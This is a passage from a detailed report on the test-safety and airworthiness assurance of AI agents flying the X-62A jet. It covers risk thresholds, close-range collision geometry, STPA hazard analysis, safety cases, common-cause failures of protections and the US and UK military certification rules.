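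The Air Force Test Center also sets numerical thresholds for its risk levels. The risk of an accident that kills someone or destroys an aircraft is low if the chance of one over the whole period the approval covers is below one in a million, medium from there up to one in 1,000, and high above that. Only hazards that the test creates or makes worse count.

The low level is a much stricter standard than Gray's comparison with normal flying. If the 21 flights up to September 2023 lasted 85 minutes each, they total about 30 hours. At three Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours, 30 hours of ordinary F-16 flying carries a mishap risk of roughly 1 in 1,100. Under the low level, a test may add only about 1/900 of that risk.

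Suppose the campaign included 100 engagements, the agent set up a collision in one engagement in 10,000, and the safeguards missed one such error in 100. The chance of a collision over the campaign would then be one in 10,000. This would add only about a ninth to the ordinary risk of 30 hours in an F-16, so Gray's description would be fair. Yet it would be medium risk by the Test Center's numbers. For the risk to be low, the safeguards would have to catch 9,999 errors out of 10,000, and a few dozen flights are too few to establish that rate.

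Reviewers don't usually work from such calculations. Demsher tells them to focus on the verbal definitions, because test programmes can rarely calculate meaningful probabilities. The policy's example of a chance below one in a million is a test within design limits that normal procedures cover. Two F-16s dogfighting under the training rules fit that description well, but an AI's first dogfight against a crewed jet didn't, because no procedure for it existed.

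The board might instead have excluded a collision between two dogfighting F-16s as a normal hazard of the job. That would be hard to defend, because the policy leaves out hazards of normal operations but counts those that come with the first tests of a new system. The Air Force hasn't published the hazard analysis for the dogfights, and it's unclear how the board reasoned.

### Does the rating hold at close range?

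Whether someone can correct the agent in time depends heavily on distance. Suppose two jets are due to pass on parallel tracks, and the agent flying one of them turns towards the other at 5 g at the last moment when the turn could still cause a collision. The safety pilot disconnects the agent 1.8 seconds later, as in the briefed case above, rolls the other way for one second and then pulls away at 5 g. The other jet holds its course.

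| Planned distance | Agent's turn begins | Distance at the pass without a takeover | Distance with a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 feet | 5.0 seconds before | 0 feet | about 1,200 feet |
| 1,000 feet | 3.5 seconds before | 0 feet | about 280 feet |

At 2,000 feet, a competent takeover leaves the jets more than twice the required 500 feet apart. At 1,000 feet, it prevents a collion but leaves them much less than 500 feet apart. If the pilot takes 2.7 seconds to take over, like the average driver in Zhang and colleagues' review, the turn away begins too late to have any effect at 1,000 feet, and the jets pass about 50 feet from a direct hit.

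So the low rating is convincing for flights against simulated opponents and reasonable for the passes at 2,000 feet. Medium seems more appropriate for head-on passes at 1,000 feet, unless the team had a protection it hasn't described or the jets came that close only in slower manoeuvres. The reported distance for Kendall's flight isn't enough to tell which of these applies.

A medium rating would also have sent the decision to a group commander, who is further from the project and probably under less pressure to keep it on schedule. The policy considers "routine supervision" enough for low-risk tests. Because the probability covers the whole period of an approval, a team could split one long campaign into ten separately approved parts and get a low rating for each, even if the whole campaign would be rated medium. The policy recommends smaller plans for complex tests, which is good advice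 for other reasons, but somebody should still add up the risk across all the parts.

### HAVE HEAT and live sensing

In April 2026, the X-62A flew 27 intercepts against a crewed T-38 in a test programme called HAVE HEAT. The agent had to work from live infrared data, which removed one of the advantages agents had in earlier tests. Those tests relied more heavily on simulated target information, according to Ryan (2026) in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*.

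In the 2024 dogfights, human operators locked on to the target while the AI flew, but in HAVE HEAT the AI locked on by itself, the test wing's spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*). Choosing the wrong target is therefore a new kind of error for these agents.

Kohler reports that the team completed all ground testing within three months. That speed could be due to practice as easily as haste, since the aircraft, the trips and the review process already existed. The overlap with HAVE HOLIDAYS, which the team tested on the same jet in the same month, is a better reason for caution. If either project changed shared software, the team would have had to repeat some of the other project's ground tests.

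Neither the official announcements nor the press accounts by Ryan, D'Urso and Air & Space Forces Magazine give the distance between the X-62A and the T-38, so it's unclear whether the agent ever had to avoid a collision.

Live sensing adds risk mainly because the agent can now be confidently wrong about where the other aircraft is. If the T-38 begins a 4 g turn just as the sensor loses it for two seconds, it will end up about 260 feet from the agent's predicted position, more than half the 500-foot bubble. The agent could also lock on to a chase aircraft, which test teams often send up to observe, and manoeuvre towards a crew that isn't expecting it. A forward-looking sensor also loses its target as the two jets pass, when a pilot most needs to know where the other one went. An agent would have to learn the human pilots' rule of turning away from the last known position.

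On a range, the team can keep these errors from becoming dangerous by tracking both aircraft independently of the agent. The jets could share their positions over a data link that isn't connected to the agent, so the team could test the agent on its own sensor without relying on that sensor for safety. If the target's direction according to the link differed from the sensor's reading by more than two degrees, which is about 920 feet at five miles, an alarm would tell the safety pilot to disconnect the agent.

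The team could also keep the two aircraft in separate height bands, say 1,000 feet apart, so that an agent flying straight at its target would still pass safely above or below it. The X-62A could probably enforce its own band automatically, since Guardrails held it between two heights in 2024. The accounts of HAVE HEAT don't mention either precaution. Both would limit what the team could learn from the flights, because 27 intercepts in separate bands would show that the agent can find a T-38 but would reveal very little about whether it can avoid one at the same height.

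## Hazard analysis and the safety case

A safety plan can control only the hazards that someone has thought of. Many older methods of finding hazards start from broken parts, such as a seized pump or a sensor that reads zero. But an AI agent can cause an accident with every part working, because its network can run without error and still output a command that makes the jet collide with another aircraft when carried out correctly.

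### Looking for unsafe commands

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines commands as well as parts, so it covers accidents in which no part fails. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it, and the standard guide is the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018). *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft computer that disables the thruster in mid-air because its data wrongly show that the craft has landed. The computer and the thruster may both be working as designed.

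Analysts begin with losses, the outcomes they can't accept, such as a death or a wrecked aircraft. They then list hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that could lead to a loss and that the design can prevent. Flying into a storm is a hazard, but the storm itself isn't, because no designer controls it. Analysts then restate each hazard as a safety constraint. If the hazard is flying too close to another aircraft, the constraint is to keep a minimum distance.

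Next, the analysts draw a control diagram. Each controller, human or machine, appears above whatever it controls, with commands running down and feedback running up. Each controller also has a process model, which is its current picture of the thing it controls. A safety pilot's process model is a mental sense of where both jets are going, while a collision filter's is a set of estimated positions and speeds.

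The analysts then ask how each command in the diagram could be unsafe. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways. For the command to break off a head-on attack, they might look like this:

- The agent never gives the command and keeps its nose on the other jet past 9,000 feet.
- The agent gives an unsafe version of it, turning left when the training rules call for a right turn.
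- The agent gives it too late, at 4,000 feet, with 2.3 seconds left.
- The command stops too soon, because a safety trip ends the turn after one second.

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts work out what could cause each unsafe command and write a requirement to prevent it. Because they go through every command, they are less likely to overlook a routine one. But STPA doesn't produce probabilities, and it still depends on the analysts thinking of the right causes.

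### Have Leash

Hobbs and colleagues applied STPA to Have Leash, their hypothetical formation-flying test, before anyone had built the system. A neural network would fly the X-62A or a specially equipped Learjet from a safe distance into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. A safety pilot and a test engineer would be on board.

The study lists five accidents: death or injury, damage to property on the ground, damage to or loss of the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure of the mission. The last may seem out of place, but a failed test means another flight, which exposes the pilots to the same dangers again. Six hazards could lead to these accidents:

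| Hazard | Possible accidents |
|---|---|
| The aircraft gets too close to another aircraft or the ground | Injury, property damage, aircraft damage |
| It goes out of control | Injury, property damage, aircraft damage |
| It leaves its permitted airspace | The same three, plus the consequences of entering prohibited airspace |
| It manoeuvres too aggressively for the pilot or the airframe | Injury, property damage, aircraft damage |
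| It loses its data before engineers can copy them | Failed mission |
| It doesn't carry out the planned test | Failed mission |

Three monitors guard against the first four hazards. The envelope monitor, which is the system of safety trips on the X-62A, checks the jet's own speed, angles and loads. A filter enforces the minimum distance and the geofence. The safety pilot backs up the filter and watches for problems that neither system covers.

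These monitors can interfere with each other. A trip disconnects the filter along with the AI, because both belong to the experimental system. If the filter commands a hard turn to avoid the leader and the turn exceeds a trip limit, the aircraft loses its automatic collision protection when it needs it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the filter to avoid collisions while staying within the envelope monitor's limits. Engineers who tested each monitor alone could easily miss this conflict.

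The study also sets four soft constraints, which the agent should learn to follow but the filter doesn't enforce. Within 500 feet of the leader horizontally, the wingman should stay at least 50 feet behind the leader's tail and no higher than the leader. Between 100 and 300 feet, it should avoid abrupt manoeuvres and close at less than 10 feet per second. It should also keep 50 feet away from the path the leader flew in the last minute, to avoid the jet wash.

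The tail constraint depends on angle as well as distance. For two F-16s, each about 50 feet long, with positions measured from the middle of each aircraft, it comes to roughly

gap behind the tail = horizontal distance × cos(aspect) − 50 feet

A wingman 120 feet directly behind the leader has a gap of 70 feet. At the same distance but 45 degrees off to one side, the gap is only 35 feet, so the wingman would have to move out to about 141 feet.

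Have Leash is a much easier case than a dogfight because the leader flies a planned, predictable path and the study rules out adversarial behaviour. An analysis of the X-62A's dogfights would also have to cover everything the opposing pilot might do.

### From a bad position to a requirement

One entry in the study's tables concerns a filter that commands the wingman to fly too close to the leader. A possible cause is an error in the leader's reported position. The study therefore requires the filter to compare each input with earlier ones and with what an aircraft can physically do. If an input looks unreasonable, the filter must alert the safety pilot that it has failed. To catch the error at its source, the leader's aircraft must also check its own sensors and mark a bad position as invalid before sending it.

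These checks would catch a sudden jump. At 550 mph and ten reports a second, a jet moves about 81 feet between reports, so a position 500 feet from the last one is obviously wrong. A slow drift is harder to catch. If the reported position drifts by 5 feet per second, each report adds only half a foot of error, but after a minute the error is 300 feet.

The AI, the filter, the envelope monitor and the crew all receive the same position data. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the safety pilot to compare the instruments with the view out of the window, which they count as a separate source. The wingman is supposed to stay no higher than the leader so that the safety pilot can see the leader, but this is a soft constraint, which the filter doesn't enforce. If the filter's position data drifted, it could make the wingman climb above the leader and hide the leader from the safety pilot, the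 only person with reliable information.

Some other causes in the tables involve no broken part. One component might send a speed in feet per second to another that expects knots, which would turn a command for 800 feet per second into one for about 1,350. The crew might also switch the filter off and then back on when the aircraft is already too close for it to work as designed.

Several of the requirements are too vague to test, calling for "reasonable" checks or for a signal "as reliable as practical". Hobbs and colleagues describe the requirements as work in progress and say that designers still have to decide how often the filter may miss a danger or raise a false alarm.

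### Claim, argument, evidence

Engineers use a safety case to argue that the aircraft meets its requirements and that meeting them would make the flight safe, since a list of requirements alone shows neither. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this agent can safely fly these 12 engagements". The context specifies which agent, aircraft and engagements the claim covers, and how safe the flights must be. The argument breaks the claim into smaller ones until evidence, such as a test result, can support each directly.

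A defeater is a reason the argument may fail. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. For example, a recording of the agent entering the 500-foot bubble would rebut the claim that it never does. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence doesn't support the claim. Learning that the simulator leaves out the other jet's wake, for example, would undercut a clean simulation record without showing that the agent is unsafe.

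Hawkins illustrates this with an insulin pump. The developers argue that the pump is safe because they have dealt with every hazard in their log: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. But earlier pumps had caused allergic reactions, which weren't in the log. Adding them fixes that gap, but the log may be missing other hazards too.

*Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) calls a rationale that exists only in people's heads an "implicit safety case". Every approved flight has at least an implicit safety case, but nobody can review the argument until it is written down.

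### AMLAS and SACE

The University of York has published two methods for building safety cases for AI. One of them, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), covers the trained component. Its six stages are setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. If a model fails at one stage, engineers go back to an earlier one. The process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking.

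AMLAS suits models that learn from a fixed set of examples, but a reinforcement-learning agent generates its own experience. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the datasets with three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers can't see while they work.

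The demonstration uses a simulated delivery vehicle, which has to reach its goal in at least 60% of runs, hit an obstacle in no more than 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In the developers' 1,000 tests, it reached the goal 60.2% of the time, hit the obstacle in 7.56% of runs and averaged 15.94 steps in the zones. The verification team then ran 250 tests that started close to the obstacle. Success fell to 57.6% and average time in the zones rose to 23.48 steps, so the vehicle failed both of those requirements.

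The hidden plan was clearly useful, but even before it, the developers' results were weaker than they looked. A 60.2% success rate in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 58%, and an average of 15.94 steps doesn't show that any particular run stayed under 20. As printed, the formulas for the computer-checked part swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so they would require a collision in at least 60% of runs. The reported results suggest that this is only a misprint, but reviewers of a safety case need to look for such errors.

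York's other method covers the whole vehicle or aircraft. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) splits the main claim into two parts. The system must be safe inside the conditions its designers defined, and it must remain safe outside them. For an AI-flown jet, the second part includes what happens when a stray aircraft enters the range. SACE also calls for engineers to look for common causes, which are single faults that defeat several protections at once. It doesn't cover the extra risks of several autonomous systems working together, which would matter for the planned four-against-four tests.

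### A safety case for one flight

Hobbs and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they were turning their analysis into a safety case. Neither that safety case nor the X-62A programme's appears to be public, so the one below is a reconstruction with invented numbers. In it, the jet has a collision filter like Have Leash's, although published accounts of the 2024 flight don't mention one.

The claim is that, on one flight, the chance of the AI causing a collision with a crewed F-16 is below one in a million, the Air Force Test Center's threshold for low risk. The context is a named version of the agent, 12 engagements in daylight, closed airspace, briefed pilots and planned passes no closer than 1,000 feet. Four smaller claims support it:

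| Claim | Evidence | Assumed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely sets up a collision | Simulated fights, and flights against simulated opponents | 1 engagement in 10,000 |
| The filter corrects the agent's errors | Tests with planted errors | Misses 1 in 100 |
| The control room calls off bad set-ups | Rehearsals using recorded flights | Misses 1 in 2 |
| The safety pilot takes over in time | Simulator trials with planted errors | Misses 1 in 10 |

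Multiplying these gives one collision in 20 million engagements, or about one in 1.7 million flights of 12 engagements. The argument also assumes that the hazard analysis found every serious way for the jets to collide and that the four protections fail independently.

The hazard analysis can be challenged because a team that borrowed Have Leash's hazard list would have assumed a predictable leader. Establishing the figure for the agent at 95% confidence would take about 30,000 error-free engagements, so nearly all of the evidence would have to come from simulation. Like any test record, that evidence would apply to only one version of the agent.

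Showing that the filter misses no more than one error in 100 would take about 300 successes in a row. The 14 successful test points that Guardrails flew on the X-62A are far fewer, and none involved another aircraft. Supporting the safety pilot's figure would take only 29 successes in a row, which a simulator could provide in a few days. But those trials have to use passes at 1,000 feet, where even a prompt takeover may leave the jets less than 300 feet apart.

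The most suspicious figure is the control room's. Assuming that it stops half of the errors is optimistic, because a radio warning is useless in the last few seconds. Without the control room, the chance of a collision would be one in 833,000, just above the limit. A team that had calculated that result first would be tempted to add a layer and assume that it halves the risk.

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA study, reports little evidence that any proposed method for quantifying confidence in an assurance argument gives trustworthy results in practice. One approach is to give each premise a confidence and multiply them, so six premises at 95% each would give about 74%. This calculation also assumes that the premises are independent.

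### One fault, several failures

The chance that two protections both fail is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

Multiplying the separate failure rates is correct only if the failures are independent. In Have Leash, the AI and the filter receive the same position data, and the ground station relies on position reports from the same aircraft. If the leader's report is wrong, the AI may steer towards the leader, the filter may find nothing to correct, and the control room's screens may show a safe distance.

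Suppose the position feed is badly wrong in one engagement in 10,000, and one in ten of these errors puts the jets on a collision course. Neither the filter nor the control room would prevent the collision. The safety pilot might miss the danger half the time, because the displays would look normal and no alarm would sound. That would add one collision per 200,000 engagements, 100 times the rate the team calculated for all other causes combined.

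| Version of the case | Chance of a collision on the flight |
|---|---|
| All protections fail independently | 1 in 1.7 million |
| They share one position feed | 1 in 16,500 |
| They share the feed, but the filter is ten times better | 1 in 16,650 |
| A separate position source exposes 99 of 100 bad feeds | 1 in 833,000 |

Improving the filter hardly helps, as with any safeguard that uses the same data as the AI. A separate position source, such as range radar, removes nearly all of the added risk. The flight still falls slightly short of the safety target, but the team now knows where to look for the remaining reduction in risk.

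Duplicating a component helps less than it seems to, for the same reason. One of Have Leash's options for protecting the filter is to run its calculation twice. If each copy fails with probability p, and a fraction β of those failures affects both copies, then

P(both copies fail) = βp + (1 − β)²p²

If each copy fails one time in 100 (p) and 10% of those failures have a cause that affects both copies (β), both fail about once in 925 times, compared with once in 10,000 if their failures were independent. If the copies run the same software on the same data, nearly every design error affects both, and the second copy protects only against hardware faults.

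A requirement that removes one danger can also create a common cause of failure. Hobbs and colleagues want the AI, the filter and the envelope monitor to stay synchronized, for example by using the same clock. That prevents timing mismatches, but a fault in the clock could then affect all three.

Protections can even fail together without sharing any equipment, because some errors are hard for all of them to catch. Suppose 90% of the agent's errors develop gradually and 10% happen in the last two seconds. The filter misses 0.1% of the gradual errors and 9.1% of the late ones, which averages 1%. The safety pilot misses 1% of the gradual errors and 91% of the late ones, which averages 10%. About one error in 120 gets past both, and nearly all of these are late errors. Multiplying the averages would give only one in 1,000. If the control room can't stop late errors either, the chance of a collision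 on the flight rises to about one in 100,000, even with a perfect position feed.

Test teams should measure protections together, on the same planted errors, rather than testing each alone and multiplying the results. They should also include many late errors, because a test with only gradual ones would make the protections look nearly perfect.

### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case that took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review's findings, quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review and reported in 2009, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers.

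The review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the safety case then became a paperwork exercise, according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reprints the findings. An AI flight programme could easily make the same mistake by treating a run of flights in which no safety pilot had to disconnect the AI, or the long record of the safety trips, as proof of safety.

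Leveson has argued that safety cases invite this problem, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. Chris Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, notes research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. Defenders point out that the Nimrod review also concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the accident. A good case would have exposed the danger, but the format did not ensure that anyone would write one.

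Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, accept that confirmation bias is a credible criticism of them. They reject the claim that engineers always write safety cases after development is over. But when engineers do, the case can't influence the design, and finding a serious flaw is very expensive.

Independent review is the usual remedy, but the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. A reviewer who just reads the finished document sees only the evidence its writers chose. Reviewers need to run their own tests, as Imrie and colleagues' verification team did, and have the power to stop the flight.

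Hawkins's remedy is to look for defeaters, the ways a safety argument could fail, from the start. Each time developers break a claim into smaller ones, they must list the serious defeaters before going further. They can then rebut a defeater, change the design or the argument, add evidence for a doubtful point, set a rule for operating the system, or monitor for problems in service. An independent review follows, and Hawkins recommends keeping the answered defeaters in the document so reviewers can see them.

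Looking for defeaters (reasons the safety argument could be wrong) during development seems better than relying on a final review, because changes are cheaper early on. But the developers choose the defeaters, and they may prefer ones they can answer. A reviewer could check how many defeaters led to a design change or a new test. A team that lists 40 and answers each with only a paragraph of text probably hasn't looked very hard.

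In the reconstructed case, the shared position feed is a defeater that the team can't resolve with written argument alone. The team could add a separate position source, or fly the passes at 2,000 feet, where a safety pilot who spots the error has more room to recover. Otherwise it has to state the one-in-16,500 risk in the safety case, and an officer has to decide whether to accept it.

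## Military airworthiness and risk acceptance

The Air Force employs both the officer who decides whether to accept such a risk and the engineers who decide whether the aircraft is fit to fly. A civil design normally needs a type certificate, the FAA's finding that it meets the civil safety rules. The X-62A didn't need one because the US armed services judge the airworthiness of their own aircraft. Department of Defense Instruction 5030.61 requires each service to assess, under its own policy, every aircraft it owns, leases, uses or modifies.

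When the Air Force Test Center leases an aircraft from a company, the Air Force oversees its airworthiness if it flies as a "public" aircraft, and FAA rules apply if it flies as a civil aircraft, according to the center's *Airworthiness* (2025).

### From criteria to a flight release

The Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2025) requires approval before an aircraft's first Air Force flight. The commander of Air Force Materiel Command holds the authority and appoints a Technical Airworthiness Authority, whose engineers assess aircraft and issue approvals.

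Engineers start from the Department of Defense's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (MIL-HDBK-516C), a long list of criteria covering areas from structures to software. The handbook is only guidance, and they select and adapt the criteria that suit a particular aircraft to form its certification basis. They then report which criteria the aircraft meets. Where it falls short, they assess the risk and restrict how crews may fly it, and an official with the right authority accepts the remaining risk.

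The U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness Approvals* (2022), a bulletin for programme offices, describes two main types of approval. A military type certificate is for a design that substantially meets its certification basis. Other designs need a military flight release, which has restrictions and an expiry date or event. Developmental test flights need a release even if the basic aircraft has a certificate. For example, a release might allow an X-62A with named equipment to fly 12 mock engagements above 10,000 feet, and expire after the last one.

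To extend a release, the programme office must report the hours flown, any Class A mishaps and any new risks. The bulletin doesn't require it to report how many times a safety pilot took over, which would be much more informative for an AI-flown jet that has never crashed.

### Covering software that changes within hours

The bulletin requires a new approval for any change to the documented configuration, although officials can correct a typing error or a tail number as an administrative change. Read strictly, this rule would require a new approval for every retrained agent, yet the Air Force Research Laboratory flew updated agents within hours.

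One approval can cover several configurations if the engineers assessed them all. At the Test Center, a chief engineer can also compare a temporary test modification with the existing release and decide that the release covers it. In September 2025, the Test Center issued a memo, valid for up to a year, that let its chief engineers issue new releases for modifications that comply with the handbook. Other modifications still went to the director of engineering.

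The X-62A's release doesn't appear to be public. It most likely covers the module that accepts outside commands, the safety trips and the flight limits, and treats the agent as any program that works within them. If so, retraining the agent would not change the approved configuration. This works well for hazards that the trips control, such as overstressing the wings.

The known trips don't limit the distance to the other jet, so the test-safety review has to address the risk of collision. A memo issued with the Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2024) similarly separates the risks inherent in a design from those of a test. But the risk of an AI-caused collision belongs to both categories, because the software makes the bad turn and the other jet is there for the test. Unless one official is clearly responsible for this risk, each office could reasonably assume that the other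 has dealt with it.

The U.S. Air Force has published very little airworthiness guidance specific to AI. Its two-page advisory, *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), warns that learned software typically fails to meet all of the handbook's software expectations. Programmes may therefore need special architectures and adapted criteria, but the advisory doesn't specify any. It also describes such software as non-deterministic, which isn't quite the problem with a frozen agent. Even if the agent always responds to the same situation in the same way, it can still be unpredictable in a new one.

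The advisory dates from October 2022, before the X-62A's AI flights that December. The *USAF Airworthiness Certification Library*, a collection of public documents maintained by the consultancy Dayton Aerospace, lists nothing newer on AI.

### The risk matrix

US military programmes rate the remaining risk using MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012), which combines the severity of an accident with its probability. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, or cost at least $10 million. The lower severity categories are critical, marginal and negligible.

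An appendix gives example probabilities for each level, which are included here with the standard's matrix:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: at least 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
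| Improbable: below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard can be removed from the risk matrix only if it no longer exists. For example, replacing the crewed F-16 with a simulated one would eliminate the risk of colliding with it, but no amount of pilot training would.

Under Defense Department acquisition rules, a programme manager can normally accept low and medium risks. The executive in charge of a group of programmes accepts serious risks, and the service's top acquisition official accepts high risks. For serious and high risks, a representative of the users must also agree. In a test, this representative comes from the organisation responsible for the people exposed and has equal rank to the official accepting the risk. This check is valuable if the opposing F-16 comes from another command, but much weaker if both jets belong to the same test wing. The Test Center's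 commanders accept the risks of the test itself.

### A mid-air collision in the matrix

A mid-air collision is catastrophic, so its rating depends only on its probability. The table below uses the invented failure rates from the reconstructed safety case and adds one protection at a time:

| Protections counted | Chance of a collision in 12 engagements | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| None: the AI alone | 1 in 830 | High |
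| Range rules and control room stop half of the errors | 1 in 1,700 | Serious |
| Safety pilot also catches 9 in 10 | 1 in 17,000 | Serious |
| Collision filter also catches 99 in 100 | 1 in 1.7 million | Medium |

The X-62A's safety trips are not counted as reducing the risk here, and the published accounts of the 2024 flight mention no collision filter, so on these numbers that flight's risk would be serious. If the filter, the AI and the control room all relied on one faulty position feed, as in the earlier example, the risk would return to serious even for the fully protected flight.

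The safety pilot cuts the risk by a factor of ten without changing the rating, because the "remote" level covers a thousandfold range of probabilities. A manager who looked only at the ratings might conclude that the pilot adds nothing. Listing the estimated probability next to the rating would prevent this mistake.

The matrix also has no low rating for a catastrophic accident, however improbable, yet Gray called every AI flight test "low risk". These may be consistent, because the Test Center uses nearly the same thresholds with different names. For a fatal accident, the standard's "medium" is the Test Center's "low", and the standard's "serious" is the Test Center's "medium". The standard allows approved variations like this, but anyone comparing two ratings needs to know which scale each one uses.

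Those accepting the risk also need to know whether the probability is for one engagement, one flight or the whole fleet. The AI alone has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a collision in each engagement. That risk is rated serious, but over 12 engagements the rating rises to high. The risk for a fully protected flight is rated medium, but if 100 aircraft each made 1,000 such flights, the chance of at least one collision would be about 6%, and the fleet's rating would be high. Programmes must therefore document the numerical definitions they use.

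A test approval provides little support for certification. The Air Force's bulletin treats any serious or high risk as evidence that a design doesn't substantially meet its certification basis. The Technical Airworthiness Authority can still issue a type certificate in that case, but protections that are good enough for one flight may not be enough for a fleet.

### How much control the software has

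MIL-STD-882E considers how much control software has as well as the probability of failure, because nobody can estimate a program's failure rate from historical data as they would for a pump. In the highest category, "autonomous", the software controls hazardous equipment and nobody can reliably intervene in time to prevent an accident. In the next, "semi-autonomous", an independent safeguard has time to act.

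By this definition, the same agent can be semi-autonomous at a distance of 30 miles and autonomous at 1,000 feet. In a head-on pass at 1,000 feet, a safety pilot on board doesn't make the agent semi-autonomous, because the pilot has no time to take over. An independent automatic guard might make it semi-autonomous if the guard acts early enough.

For a catastrophic hazard, both categories require the most rigorous work. Engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. Having a safety pilot therefore doesn't reduce this work, even in a long-range fight where the pilot has plenty of time to intervene.

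It's not obvious how to do such an analysis on a neural network. The code that runs the network may be a few hundred lines of multiplication and addition, and reading it would reveal almost nothing about how the agent fights. The agent's behaviour depends on the network's parameters, which the 2012 standard doesn't mention. Engineers could reasonably also analyse the training and the trained network, but they would have to agree on what analysis would be sufficient.

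If a programme doesn't complete the required work, it must record the software's contribution to the risk as high. The manager then either pays for the missing work or asks for formal acceptance of a high risk. The rule is sensible because it prevents a team from treating a lack of evidence as evidence of safety.

An optional appendix rates a software defect by counting the independent protections left after the defect appears. For a catastrophic accident, the risk is high if none remain, serious with one, medium with two and low with three. If the agent turns towards the other jet five seconds before a collision, the safety pilot and the opposing pilot might each still prevent it, which would make the risk medium. In the last second neither could, so the risk would be high without an automatic guard. If the error can happen at either moment, the team should use the higher rating.

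This method requires no invented probabilities, which is an advantage for an AI agent. But a filter that shares the agent's position data shouldn't count as an independent protection.

### Weapons policy and test guidance

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapon systems, uses "autonomous" in yet another sense. The January 2023 edition calls a weapon autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive also requires new tests after software changes to check that safety features still work.

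The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms, set a safe distance between aircraft, or replace an airworthiness approval. If a human chose every target, a drone could fly itself 500 feet from a crewed fighter without the senior review required for autonomous weapons, but it would still need separate approval to fly. A weapon that passed the review could still be unsafe to fly next to.

Defense Department Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational tests show whether ordinary crews can use a system in realistic conditions. A department guidebook from February 2025 covers developmental testing of AI-enabled systems, which shows whether they work as specified. Neither publication replaces a flight release, but both will matter more as AI agents move from the X-62A test aircraft towards service.

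### The British approach

The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed after training and operate only in defined conditions. It also suggests using conventional safety monitors to limit what the whole system can do. Safety-related systems that adapt in use would bring "significant certification challenges" until engineers better understand how to assure them.

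The X-62A's agents would probably fit much of this advice, since they were almost certainly frozen in flight and conventional safety trips monitored them. They fit less well with the authority's example of a suitable training method, which is supervised learning from large, high-quality datasets. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, which leaves no fixed dataset for a reviewer to inspect.

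The British guidance suggests that when AI replaces a human or older software, performance at least as good overall may be an appropriate target. This is hard to demonstrate, because matching the F-16's record would take roughly 100,000 error-free hours. The authority accepts that nobody can test an AI in all foreseeable conditions, and wants developers to plan for anomalous behaviour and keep looking for evidence that the system is unsafe.

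Like the US Air Force, the UK separates development flying from full certification. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 5000 Series* (2026) includes a Military Permit to Fly for development. The main difference is that the UK's regulator doesn't belong to the service that wants the aircraft, although it is still part of the Ministry of Defence. The UK set up the authority in 2010, after the Nimrod review called for an independent regulator.

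### Can the Air Force judge its own aircraft?

The US Air Force owns the X-62A, supplied some of its AI agents, judges its airworthiness and approves its tests. An organisation that wants a programme to succeed has a reason to underestimate its risks.

The Air Force separates these jobs internally. Its 2025 policy requires an airworthiness office "sufficiently independent" of programmes and operational influence to make objective assessments. Members of the Test Center's safety boards must not have a stake in the test's success. These protections are useful because a programme manager under deadline pressure can't simply overrule an engineer's finding.

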